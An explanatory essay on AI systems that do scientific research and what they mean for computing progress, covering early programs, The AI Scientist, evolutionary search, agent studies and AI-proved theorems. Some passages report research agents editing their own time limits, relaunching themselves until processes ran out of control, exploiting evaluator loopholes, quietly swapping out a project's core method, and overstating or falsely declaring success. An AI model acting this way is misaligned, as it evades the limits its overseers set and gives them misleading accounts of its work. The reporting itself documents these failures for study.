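# AI that does its own scientific research, and what it means for the pace of progress in computing

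## What independent research by an AI would involve

Automated research is scientific work in which an AI system does steps that a human researcher would otherwise do, such as finding a question, running experiments, interpreting the results and writing them up. The form that would affect computing most is still partly hypothetical. In it, a company that builds computers would also own an AI system that writes and publishes articles on computer design. The company's engineers would use the ideas that hold up to build the next generation of computers. The AI would then run on those computers and write its next articles with more computing power than before.

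How fast such a cycle could run depends on how much of the research the system does without people, and on how long it takes to build a machine based on a published idea.

### Four jobs

"Independent" is a loose word because a research project contains at least four jobs: choosing the question, doing the work, judging the result and deciding what to do next. In computer design, choosing the question might mean deciding that a processor's memory system is worth a month of study. Doing the work means writing code, running simulations and deriving results. Judging the result means asking whether it is correct and whether it matters. The next step could be to follow up the result, drop it, publish it or spend money to build it.

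A system can do some of these jobs without the others. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which produced ideas, experiments and finished machine-learning papers, and reviewed the papers itself. People supplied the general theme, judged which outputs were most promising at each stage and kept those, and picked the three papers to submit.

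A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps itself, using tools such as code, simulators and literature search. How long it can work unattended depends largely on whether it has a good evaluator, a program that scores candidate results automatically, such as a proof checker, benchmark or simulator. An agent with a good evaluator can try thousands of candidates overnight, but otherwise the work can go only as fast as someone can read the output.

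### From algorithm to factory

An article on computer design could concern any of several layers. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, which today's AI models do constantly, illustrates these layers.

The algorithm, the list of steps that gives the answer, is at the top. The school method needs eight multiplications to multiply two tables of two rows and two columns, but the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. A programmer writes the algorithm as code, and a program called a compiler translates the code into the basic instructions that a particular processor can execute. Because fetching numbers from memory is slow, a good compiler arranges those instructions so that the processor uses each number several times after fetching it.

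Computer architecture is the layer below the compiler. It covers the processor's instructions, memory system and working units, and how they work together. An architect might add a unit that only multiplies tables of numbers, and must then decide how much fast memory to put beside it. Engineers next describe the circuit in detailed code at register-transfer level, or RTL, which specifies which values sit in which small storage cells and what happens to them at each tick of the clock. Design software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which gives every gate a place and every wire a route. At tape-out, the finished layout goes to the factory, which prints it onto silicon. The lowest layer is the design of the transistors and of the process that makes them.

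Trying out an idea gets slower and more expensive the closer the work is to hardware. A programmer can test a change to a compiler in minutes on an existing machine. A mistake in a chip design that isn't caught before the design goes to the factory can take months and another round of manufacturing to fix.

Software progress happens in the upper layers. It means getting the same AI performance from less compute, which is the amount of calculation available for running AI, training it and doing experiments. It also includes better ways of training the models. Hardware progress means getting more compute for the same money or electricity. The two gains multiply, so if new code needs half the calculation and new chips deliver twice as much of it per dollar, the same budget pays for four times as many experiments. A company can use that surplus to train a larger model, run more copies of its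 research agents, or give each agent more trials. Any of these gives the AI more to work with when it returns to research.

Better software takes effect much sooner than better chip technology because it can run on chips that a company already owns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses such differences to distinguish three feedback loops. It estimates the main delay for software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

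### Amdahl's law

Delays of this kind limit what faster research can achieve, and a short formula gives the size of the limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it holds for any job of which only a part gets faster. Let p be the share of the work that somebody accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. Then

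speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an AI makes a share p of a project's original time s times faster, that share shrinks to p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Suppose a chip project takes 100 days, 50 for thinking and coding and 50 for waiting on manufacture and tests. If an AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster, those 50 days become half a day. The project then takes 50.5 days, a speed-up of 1.98, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2.

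Raising p, the share of the work that the AI can accelerate, saves far more time than making the AI faster. If the AI can accelerate 95 days of a 100-day project by a factor of 100, the project takes just under six days, a speed-up of about 17. Replacing a physical test with an adequate simulation can therefore save more time than speeding up an already fast agent.

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another. A company with very cheap AI labour would probably reorganise the project, for instance by exploring many designs while it waits for one to come back from the factory. The formula also measures only time, so if the AI finds a better design in the same 50.5 days, the speed-up does not include that improvement.

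### Where the idea came from

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

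Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and predicted that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, machines of its kind would design all later ones. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first one before the end of the twentieth century.

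Good's argument is weakest in the step from better designs to an intelligence explosion. His premise covers only intellectual work, and by Amdahl's law, manufacture and testing could still hold the whole cycle to a modest pace. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Good did consider whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and in 1962 he called it "odds on" that there was none.

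Meanwhile, other researchers were building programs that did small pieces of science. At Stanford, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, presented the first steps of Meta-DENDRAL, a program meant to form scientific theory as well as apply it. It worked on mass spectrometry, in which chemists break molecules apart and work out their structure from the masses of the fragments. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain that the program inferred hypotheses linking known structures to their measured spectra, which a sister program then used to identify other molecules. People chose the problem and supplied the data. They also supplied much of the chemistry for the DENDRAL programs as a whole. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, recall a chemist working with a programmer almost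 daily to transfer what he knew. They judged the programs' effect on the practice of organic chemistry "quite limited".

Douglas Lenat's AM, from the mid-1970s, worked in mathematics, where experiments need only computer time. Lenat gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and some two hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and looking for patterns among them. In one hour-long run, AM defined two hundred new concepts, about half of them reasonable. They included the natural numbers, the primes and the theorem that every whole number above one factors into primes in only one way. Nearly all of this was old mathematics. AM's progress then slowed, because heuristics suited to sets were little help with concepts further from set theory. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat (1983), in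 *EURISKO*, later attributed much of AM's early success to the programming language, Lisp. AM worked by altering small pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that the altered code often expressed a sensible idea.

With Eurisko, AM's successor, Lenat tried to remove the obstacle by having the program revise its own heuristics, an early and small-scale form of the self-improvement Good had described. It partly worked. Eurisko found useful new heuristics, but its attempts to rewrite its own control code always ended in bugs. Its most famous success was in a naval war game played with spaceships, where a fleet it had designed won a national tournament in July 1981. Lenat, who went through the results each morning to throw out bad heuristics and reward good ones, gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. A simulator evaluated the designs, so Eurisko became expert in the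 simulator's rules, and Lenat conceded that it had mostly found loopholes in them. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crewmen to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard.

The work on chips began that same month. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982), in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, set Eurisko to look for devices that would suit chips with several stacked layers of transistors, which Gibbons was making in his laboratory at Stanford. In a first trial Eurisko quickly produced the standard transistor types, but the researchers had chosen a descriptive language in which those were short expressions, and they were not surprised. They then described devices as blocks of small tiles of five materials and let the program combine tiles blindly. Thousands of hours of computing yielded almost nothing. (Their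 figures for how rare a good device was range from one in 10,000 to less than one in a billion.)

Adding about a hundred heuristics increased the time per design from 0.9 seconds to about 30, but six of the first twelve designs were now valuable. One heuristic, which made an existing structure more symmetric, produced all six. Gibbons had already invented one of them. Another, the twelfth design, computed two basic logic functions, NAND and OR, at the same time, which the researchers had not expected to be possible in so small a structure. Gibbons fabricated it successfully in April 1982.

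An AI program, Eurisko, helped to invent a working electronic device more than forty years ago. Sparkes and colleagues claim more, writing that it was successful in "optimising the design of integrated circuits for microchips", whereas the 1982 paper describes a new building block that worked in a laboratory. People chose the problem, the materials, the level of description and the tests of merit, and they built the device. They also caught errors. The program once wrongly reported that a design was a memory cell, and Lenat and colleagues traced the mistake to a bug that Eurisko had introduced into its own code, which treated opposite edges of the design as neighbours.

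Adam, a laboratory robot that a group at Aberystwyth University put into service at the end of 2005, could also run physical experiments. It looked for the genes in baker's yeast that carry the instructions for certain enzymes, proteins that drive chemical reactions in the cell. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism. It picked candidate genes by comparing them with genes of known function in other organisms, then predicted which nutrients would affect the growth of a yeast strain lacking each gene. It ran up to a thousand experiments a day, growing the strains and analysing their growth curves, and the findings could be added to the model for the next round. Within this narrow field, Adam did part of each of the four jobs.

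Sparkes and colleagues, who built Adam, report that it generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. They verified three of its conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the published literature. People had chosen yeast and the type of question, assembled the model and the databases, and kept the machine stocked. The researchers also found that Adam had wrongly identified one gene as the source of an enzyme called glutaminase, although its growth experiments supported that conclusion. The gene also helps regulate the cell's metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation. More experiments of the same design would only have added support for the wrong conclusion.

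## How an AI system gets from a question to a finished paper

Adam could study only yeast enzymes. The research agents of the 2020s have a much broader range because they use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write prose and code on almost any subject. The AI Scientist, first released in 2024, is an ordinary program that calls existing language models one after another, runs the code they write and passes the results to the next stage. It contains no special model for science. Yamada and colleagues limited it to machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer.

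The system has two modes. In the template mode, a person supplies a small working experiment, such as code that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare, and the system proposes changes to it and tests them. In the open-ended mode, the system receives only a theme and writes its code from scratch. A template provides a program that already runs and a baseline result to beat, but it limits the system to questions it can answer by editing that program. The open-ended mode removes this limit, but the system then has to find its own data and build its own baseline, and it can get either wrong.

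### From idea to draft

The system first builds an archive of ideas. A language model receives the theme or template and all the ideas so far, then writes a new one that should differ from them. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the template mode, the model also rates its idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Separate runs often produce very similar ideas, and the ratings do little to distinguish between ideas. Yamada and colleagues published the archive from one run on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In that run, the model gave 19 ideas in a row a 9 for interest.

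The model then checks whether the idea is new. It searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, in up to ten rounds, reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time, and drops the idea if it overlaps too much with an existing paper. The search can miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different words, so the system can write a whole paper without discovering that its idea is already known. But one of its proposals closely resembled a study that a human team later published in a physics journal, although the human team carried the idea out better.

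In the template mode, the system lists up to five experiments, and a coding assistant edits the template for each in turn. If the program crashes, the assistant gets the error message and up to four more tries. After every experiment, the system writes notes in a journal, which it later uses to draft the paper.

The open-ended mode uses a tree search instead. Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashes, the system labels the node as buggy. In each round it picks several nodes and extends them in parallel, by trying to repair a buggy node or improve a working one. A language model chooses the most promising working nodes from their results, training curves and plots. The search has four stages:

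1. get a simple version of the experiment to run;
2. tune its settings;
3. carry out the main experiments;
4. remove components one at a time to see which of them matter (an "ablation study").

The best node of each stage becomes the starting point of the next. For the papers it sent to human reviewers, the team limited each search to 57 nodes and each node to an hour of running time.

The most serious failures occur when code runs without errors but tests the wrong thing. Yamada and colleagues report comparisons between networks of unequal size, and language-modelling experiments in which the code showed the model the upcoming text it was supposed to predict. In some runs, the system hit the time limit and edited the limit instead of shortening the experiment. In another, it repeatedly relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew out of control. The team had put few barriers around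 the system and now strongly recommends isolating it from the rest of the computer.

The system plots the saved numbers, and a model that can interpret images checks the figures for missing legends or misleading axes. If it finds such a fault, the system sends the node back for repair. Unreadable plots still get through, as do figures repeated in the main text and the appendix.

The system then fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and figures, and searches the literature again for works to cite. The drafts can overstate the results. One paper, on a method for generating data by removing noise, described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong graphics processor, because the model had no information about its hardware and made up an answer. The main table of results, however, matched the experimental logs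 exactly.

Papers of this kind are cheap to produce. In one set of template runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, turned 51 ideas into 37 complete papers for about $250. An open-ended run takes from several hours to 15 hours.

### Judging the papers

The last stage is an automated review. A language model reviews the paper five separate times, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The same model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the reviews into one set of scores and a decision to accept or reject the paper.

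Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer by comparing its decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, so guessing scores about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. Its training data might have included those decisions, so the team also tested it on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in that data, and it scored 66%. For a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. When one committee's decisions were treated as correct, the other committee also scored 66%.

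The two kinds of reviewer nevertheless make opposite mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. For the human committees, the figures were 17% and 52%. Passing the automated review is therefore a fairly lenient test. The comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences, and because the accepted ICLR papers were final revisions while the rejected ones were first submissions.

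The team used this reviewer to measure what makes the papers better. Among language models released from 2023 to 2025, newer ones tended to produce higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers from the newest models came close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. The average score also rose with more compute, when the team increased the number of experiments in the last two stages of the tree search from 4 to 32.

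Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that led the project with university partners, calls the improvement with newer models a "clear scaling law". That seems too strong. Each model's score is based on three or six papers, and the compute test used only three ideas. Both trends are plausible, but they are trends in an AI reviewer's scores, and a better model may improve the writing more than the science.

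### The peer-review test

As a harder test, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the open-ended mode to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. Workshops publish more exploratory research than the main conference and have a lower bar for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

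One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. In its own review of all three, the team judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

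The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. It tested whether penalizing large differences between a neural network's internal representations of successive symbols would help it handle new arithmetic expressions. The penalty did not help and sometimes did harm. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test problems were also in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets at random without comparing them. Reviewers who saw only the paper were unlikely to notice this. The paper also described the penalty so unclearly that one reviewer's summary placed it in the wrong part of the network.

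Before submission, people narrowed 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 drafts down to three papers. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code really tested it and whether the formatting was right, but did not edit the papers. The team correctly points out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this selection, along with many worse ones. However, an independent researcher also has to know which of 37 drafts to submit. The success rate of one in three is for hand-picked papers, and the typical draft was probably worse.

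### Evolutionary search against an evaluator

In the AI Scientist, language models choose the metrics for success only after they have an idea, then pick the experiments that look best and review the finished paper. The other main design for research agents replaces these judgements with an evaluator that a person writes in advance. The system then searches for whatever scores highest on it.

Evolutionary search takes its name from the biological pattern of variation and selection. The system keeps a collection of programs, makes altered versions of them and retains the versions that do well. Older systems of this kind made mostly random changes, and most random changes to a program break it. In newer ones, such as AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google presented in 2025, a language model makes the changes. It can read the code and propose an edit for a reason, much as heuristics helped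 Eurisko where blind combination had yielded almost nothing. In outline, the procedure is:

```
archive = [(starting program, its score)]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = sample programs from archive,
              favouring high scores but keeping some variety
    child   = language model rewrites the parents,
              given their code and scores
    score   = evaluator(child)
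    if child works and is good or unusual enough:
        add (child, score) to archive

return the best program in archive
```

Suppose the aim is a faster program for multiplying two tables of numbers. The evaluator runs each new program on tables whose product is already known, discards any program that gets a wrong answer, and times the rest. The language model might be given one earlier program that fetches numbers from memory in a good order and another that needs fewer multiplications, and combine the two. The archive keeps a variety of programs, not just the current fastest, because a slow, awkward program may be one edit away from a very fast one.

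This method fits questions whose answer is a program, or something a program can produce, and for which a computer can score each attempt quickly and reliably. Examples include writing faster code and, given a good simulator, finding a rule that tells a processor which data to keep in its fast memory. The pace of the research depends largely on how long each test takes. If a test takes a minute, one machine can score 1,440 candidates a day, but if it takes an hour, only 24. A graded score also helps, because a result of only "right" or "wrong" doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

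Many research questions do not fit this kind of search. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, point out that AlphaEvolve requires a human expert to define a clear metric beforehand. No such metric exists for whether a question is worth asking or whether an explanation of a result is right. The search also optimises exactly what the evaluator measures, so it can exploit loopholes, as Eurisko did with its 101-man crews. If the evaluator times programs on tables of only one size, the winner may be slow on every other size. The output is a program with a score, so someone still has to work out why the program is better before there is much to write a paper about.

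### Four attempts with little help

Trehan and Chopra tested how far language models could get from an idea to a paper with only basic tools and no elaborate search. They set up six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate ideas and hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, revise the project and outline the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out the experiments and wrote the text. The ideas came from combining pairs of published papers. People chose the final four, after asking researchers who had written the original papers for an opinion on three of them. Three of the four projects failed.

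One project aimed to train players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to work out how an unfamiliar partner sends signals. It failed while the agents were still writing code. The instructions asked for the whole experiment in a single file, and the model produced a simplified version labelled a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton". It also kept returning to an unmaintained version of the Hanabi software, despite repeated instructions to use another. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the model's training data, in which the old version was presumably common.

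Another project was meant to combine two existing methods into a planner that looks ahead through possible futures, including chance events. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. Claude Code treated the delay as a fault and replaced the look-ahead search, the main point of the project, with a standard method. The evaluation agent noticed the substitution. The experiment was uninformative for another reason too, because the test game was so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe.

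The third failure was an attempt to train an AI's internal model of its surroundings on what an image-understanding system detects in a scene, instead of on raw pixels. Testing this required a working copy of an earlier system, Dreamer, for comparison. The coding agent rebuilt Dreamer in a different programming framework but mistakenly gave it zeros instead of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The copy performed 95% below published results, so beating it would not have shown that the new method was better than Dreamer.

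The project that succeeded was about "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The agents proposed to send the chatbot the same prompt several times and treat widely differing answers as a sign of an attack. This detector missed between 85% and 98% of harmful prompts. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails. The main reason was that well-trained chatbots refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words every time, so the detector classified those prompts as safe. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including the resulting paper. Three AI reviewers and one person assessed it, and the person rated it a borderline accept.

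Trehan and Chopra reported on the conference's checklist that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing, but their own small share mattered a great deal. They picked this idea because it was easier to carry out than the others, caught meaningless output that the agents had missed, and edited the draft with Claude Code to tone down its claims. Left alone, the agents tended to declare success on failed experiments and to call their work the "first ever" of its kind.

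Four projects are too few to give a success rate, and the team changed its methods between them, so the failures are more useful as a list of things to guard against. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one such guard into PaperClaw, the system they describe in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*. Before running an experiment, PaperClaw records what would count as support or refutation, and it is instructed not to loosen that standard afterwards.

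### Leaving the question to the AI

In the work described so far, people specified the field closely and decided which results to show. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) and the instructions to the system left the field much more open, describing it in only one or two sentences as societal problems that someone could study with open data. Fujimura also reported every run of the final system. The research agent used GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than those in the earlier studies.

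The agent chose its question by following a written procedure of about 2,400 words. It first noted the three most obvious questions and penalised them for being obvious. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and looked for fields outside computer science where each would let people judge something they could not judge before. From these it wrote at least twelve more questions. It dropped or revised questions that failed certain checks, such as those whose answers followed from the definitions or those that no public data could settle. A second AI model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the best five, and the agent then chose one using its own scores.

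All five runs ended in a finished paper. The agents produced 77 candidate questions in total. Choosing one took 33 to 72 minutes per run, and the first draft was complete after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work. All local computation ran on a single laptop, and nobody gave the agents research advice. Four of the five papers used numerical summaries of satellite images to study subjects such as tree cover and wetlands. The fifth was about the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together. No run had access to another's work, so the similarity probably comes from the procedure, which favours recent technologies with open data, and from the model itself.

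The sentence that sets the research area appears to have a large effect on which questions the system proposes. During development, Fujimura replaced "computer science" with a hint about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidate questions concerned society or the environment. Under the earlier instruction, one run had proposed seven questions about storage, caching and similar topics, which seemed to reflect the limits on its own disk space and computing. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment.

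A reviewer agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had access to the code and records and could rerun each study. It reproduced the reported numbers every time and objected mostly to how the drafts interpreted them. The worst case was a paper on matching similar wetlands, in which satellite summaries seemed to improve the matches. Scrambled summaries, included as a control, changed the results just as much. The agent that wrote the paper had set a rule in advance to qualify its claim if this happened, but it left the qualification out of the abstract. After the review, it rewrote the main result to say that no improvement from the summaries had been established.

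The five runs differ slightly from those originally planned. Fujimura had registered a plan for five runs that excluded an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three, Fujimura amended the plan to include the pilot and cancelled the last run. The paper discloses this change, and the pilot used the same system.

All the reviewers in the study were AI systems. Two more models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read only the finished papers and gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Gemini considered all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder was more often undecided. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for the main track of a leading conference. Nobody had checked these scores against human decisions, and The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, an older model, had accepted about half of the papers that people rejected. Both models scored the papers well for correctness,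 but their low marks for novelty and generality may be more informative. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design of the study.

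## Which kinds of original research AI can do now

Fujimura's agents got their numbers right, but their AI reviewers could not settle whether the papers were worth writing. What AI can do in research depends heavily on how the results are checked. A program can check a proof or time code, but for much other research an expert has to judge whether the question was good and whether the evidence answers it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. That summer, agents with generous budgets had spent six days on each of two machine learning research questions, and the experts who graded their papers rejected both.

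### Results that a proof settles

Many of the new theorems come with a proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the argument in formal notation, and a checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the article, but that takes far less time than refereeing a long proof. Mathematicians can therefore know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes one such case in *The Mathocalypse*: OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with a Lean certificate. A day later, it appeared that no human had understood it,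 and that the same was true of almost all the other proofs in the release.

The day before that release, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two assumptions that underlie much of the theory of which problems are hard, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map with n places. The textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought only small improvements, and many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

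They then used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. If a fast algorithm for a new problem would also yield a fast algorithm for 3SUM, the new problem was presumably hard. Computer scientists call this translation from one problem to another a reduction.

The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Both come from a single algorithm that multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. The first table is tall and thin, with N rows and D columns, and the second is short and wide, with D rows and N columns, so their product has N² entries. Suppose only N²/√D of these are needed. Computing them one by one takes about N²√D steps, because each entry takes D multiplications. A fast method for the whole product takes about N² steps, because it has to write down every entry. The new algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063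 steps, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

The new algorithm builds on a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Like Strassen's method, Coppersmith's replaces one multiplication of large tables with several multiplications of smaller ones, and repeats this until it is multiplying single numbers. The work forms a tree, with the multiplications of single numbers at the tips. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry.

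This would save little if each wanted entry needed many tips of its own, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that each entry has just one tip to itself and shares all its others with many entries, so the total stays below N². The additions that prepare the numbers for the tips don't use up the saving either, because each involves only one of the two tables, so the algorithm can do it once and reuse the answer. The two researchers had previously tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas, without success.

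The remaining steps used existing reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for such a product into fast algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems, such as comparing two documents with a tree-like structure. Researchers had designed these reductions to show that picking out entries of the product must be hard if 3SUM and APSP are. Each translation step loses part of the saving, which is one reason why the new exponents are so close to the old ones.

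Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on the assumption that a related problem is hard. The model instead found an algorithm that refutes the assumption, first for average cases and then for the worst case. The model produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during the session, with no human input.

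Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two theorists in September, under a confidentiality agreement. They worked to understand it, simplified it, and replaced the model's reduction with published ones. They also extended the algorithm to answer requests for single entries as they arrive, which refuted parts of three further conjectures. Claude helped with the writing, the figures and the checking of details. Once the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model verified its main results in Lean.

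People did less here than in any project described so far, but they still did part of each job except the central discovery. An employee chose the field and the starting problem. Others at Anthropic had to see that the result mattered and find specialists who could explain it. One successful session is also not enough to estimate a success rate. A rough rate is available for OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It reported solutions or progress on 372, or about one in eleven.

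That release included a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard algorithm since the 1960s needed about n log n operations for n measurements. On 24 November, OpenAI released a much stronger result. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough, and that OpenAI's proof also rules out any further reduction. The proof counts linear operations, which add numbers or multiply them by constants.

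The same evening, OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and columns, the school method takes about n³ steps and Strassen's takes about n^2.81. OpenAI's October release lowered the best proven exponent from just under 2.372 to 9/4, or 2.25, and the November proof established that no method has a lower one. Aaronson found the November proof more surprising, because he had expected proving any limit above 2 to be extremely hard.

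OpenAI also released results that day on linear programming, the task of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when every cost and limit is a weighted sum. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two questions they settled the big open problems of optimisation. One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a polyhedron in many dimensions, and the conjecture held that a short path along its edges joins any two corners. Lean verified the disproof. The simplex method, a classic method for linear programming, moves from corner to corner along these edges, so the disproof means that no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee a short route from every starting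 corner.

People contributed more to the last of these results, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network where each link has a price. Their algorithm solves a decades-old open problem by finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. In their account, quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the three then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month on finding shortest routes from one starting point, already cites their result and includes its own Lean proofs.

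### What the theorems do for a computer

A great theorem need not make any computer faster. Suppose that a program has to solve 3SUM for a billion numbers. At n² steps, the textbook method needs 10^18. With the new exponent, the count is

(10^9)^1.9992 = 10^18 × (10^9)^(−0.0008) ≈ 0.984 × 10^18

The saving is about 1.6%. Halving the work would require a list of about 2^1250 numbers, a count 377 digits long.

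Even 1.6% is too high an estimate. An exponent describes how the work grows with n and leaves out the constant factor, a fixed multiplier that can differ greatly between algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in their algorithms "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form. The version behind the published exponents also works only if the tall table has at least D^18 rows, which is about 69 billion even when D is only 4. Older algorithms had already divided the n² steps for 3SUM by factors that grow with the logarithm of n. That logarithm is about 30 for a billion numbers, so if constants are ignored, the older algorithms are much faster at this size.

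The linear-time algorithm for spanning trees replaces one that was already almost linear. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function. In *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, the software developer Cristian points out that this factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A small difference in constant factors could therefore wipe out the gain. A linear-time algorithm that uses random choices has also existed since 1995.

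The Fourier transform is a better candidate for a practical gain. For a billion measurements, log n is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5, so the number of operations would fall by a factor of five or six if the constant factors were equal, but they may be very different. Counting operations also ignores the time spent fetching numbers from memory. OpenAI's October algorithm offered no prospect of a practical gain, because it lowered the power of the logarithm only from 1 to about 0.9999999999999.

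Other important theorems cannot speed anything up directly, because they prove that something is impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November that VP and VNP are different. This means that computing the permanent, a quantity defined from a table of numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson describes this as a long-standing warm-up for the most famous open question in the field, whether P equals NP. Earlier that month, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most specialists did not expect to exist, and does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

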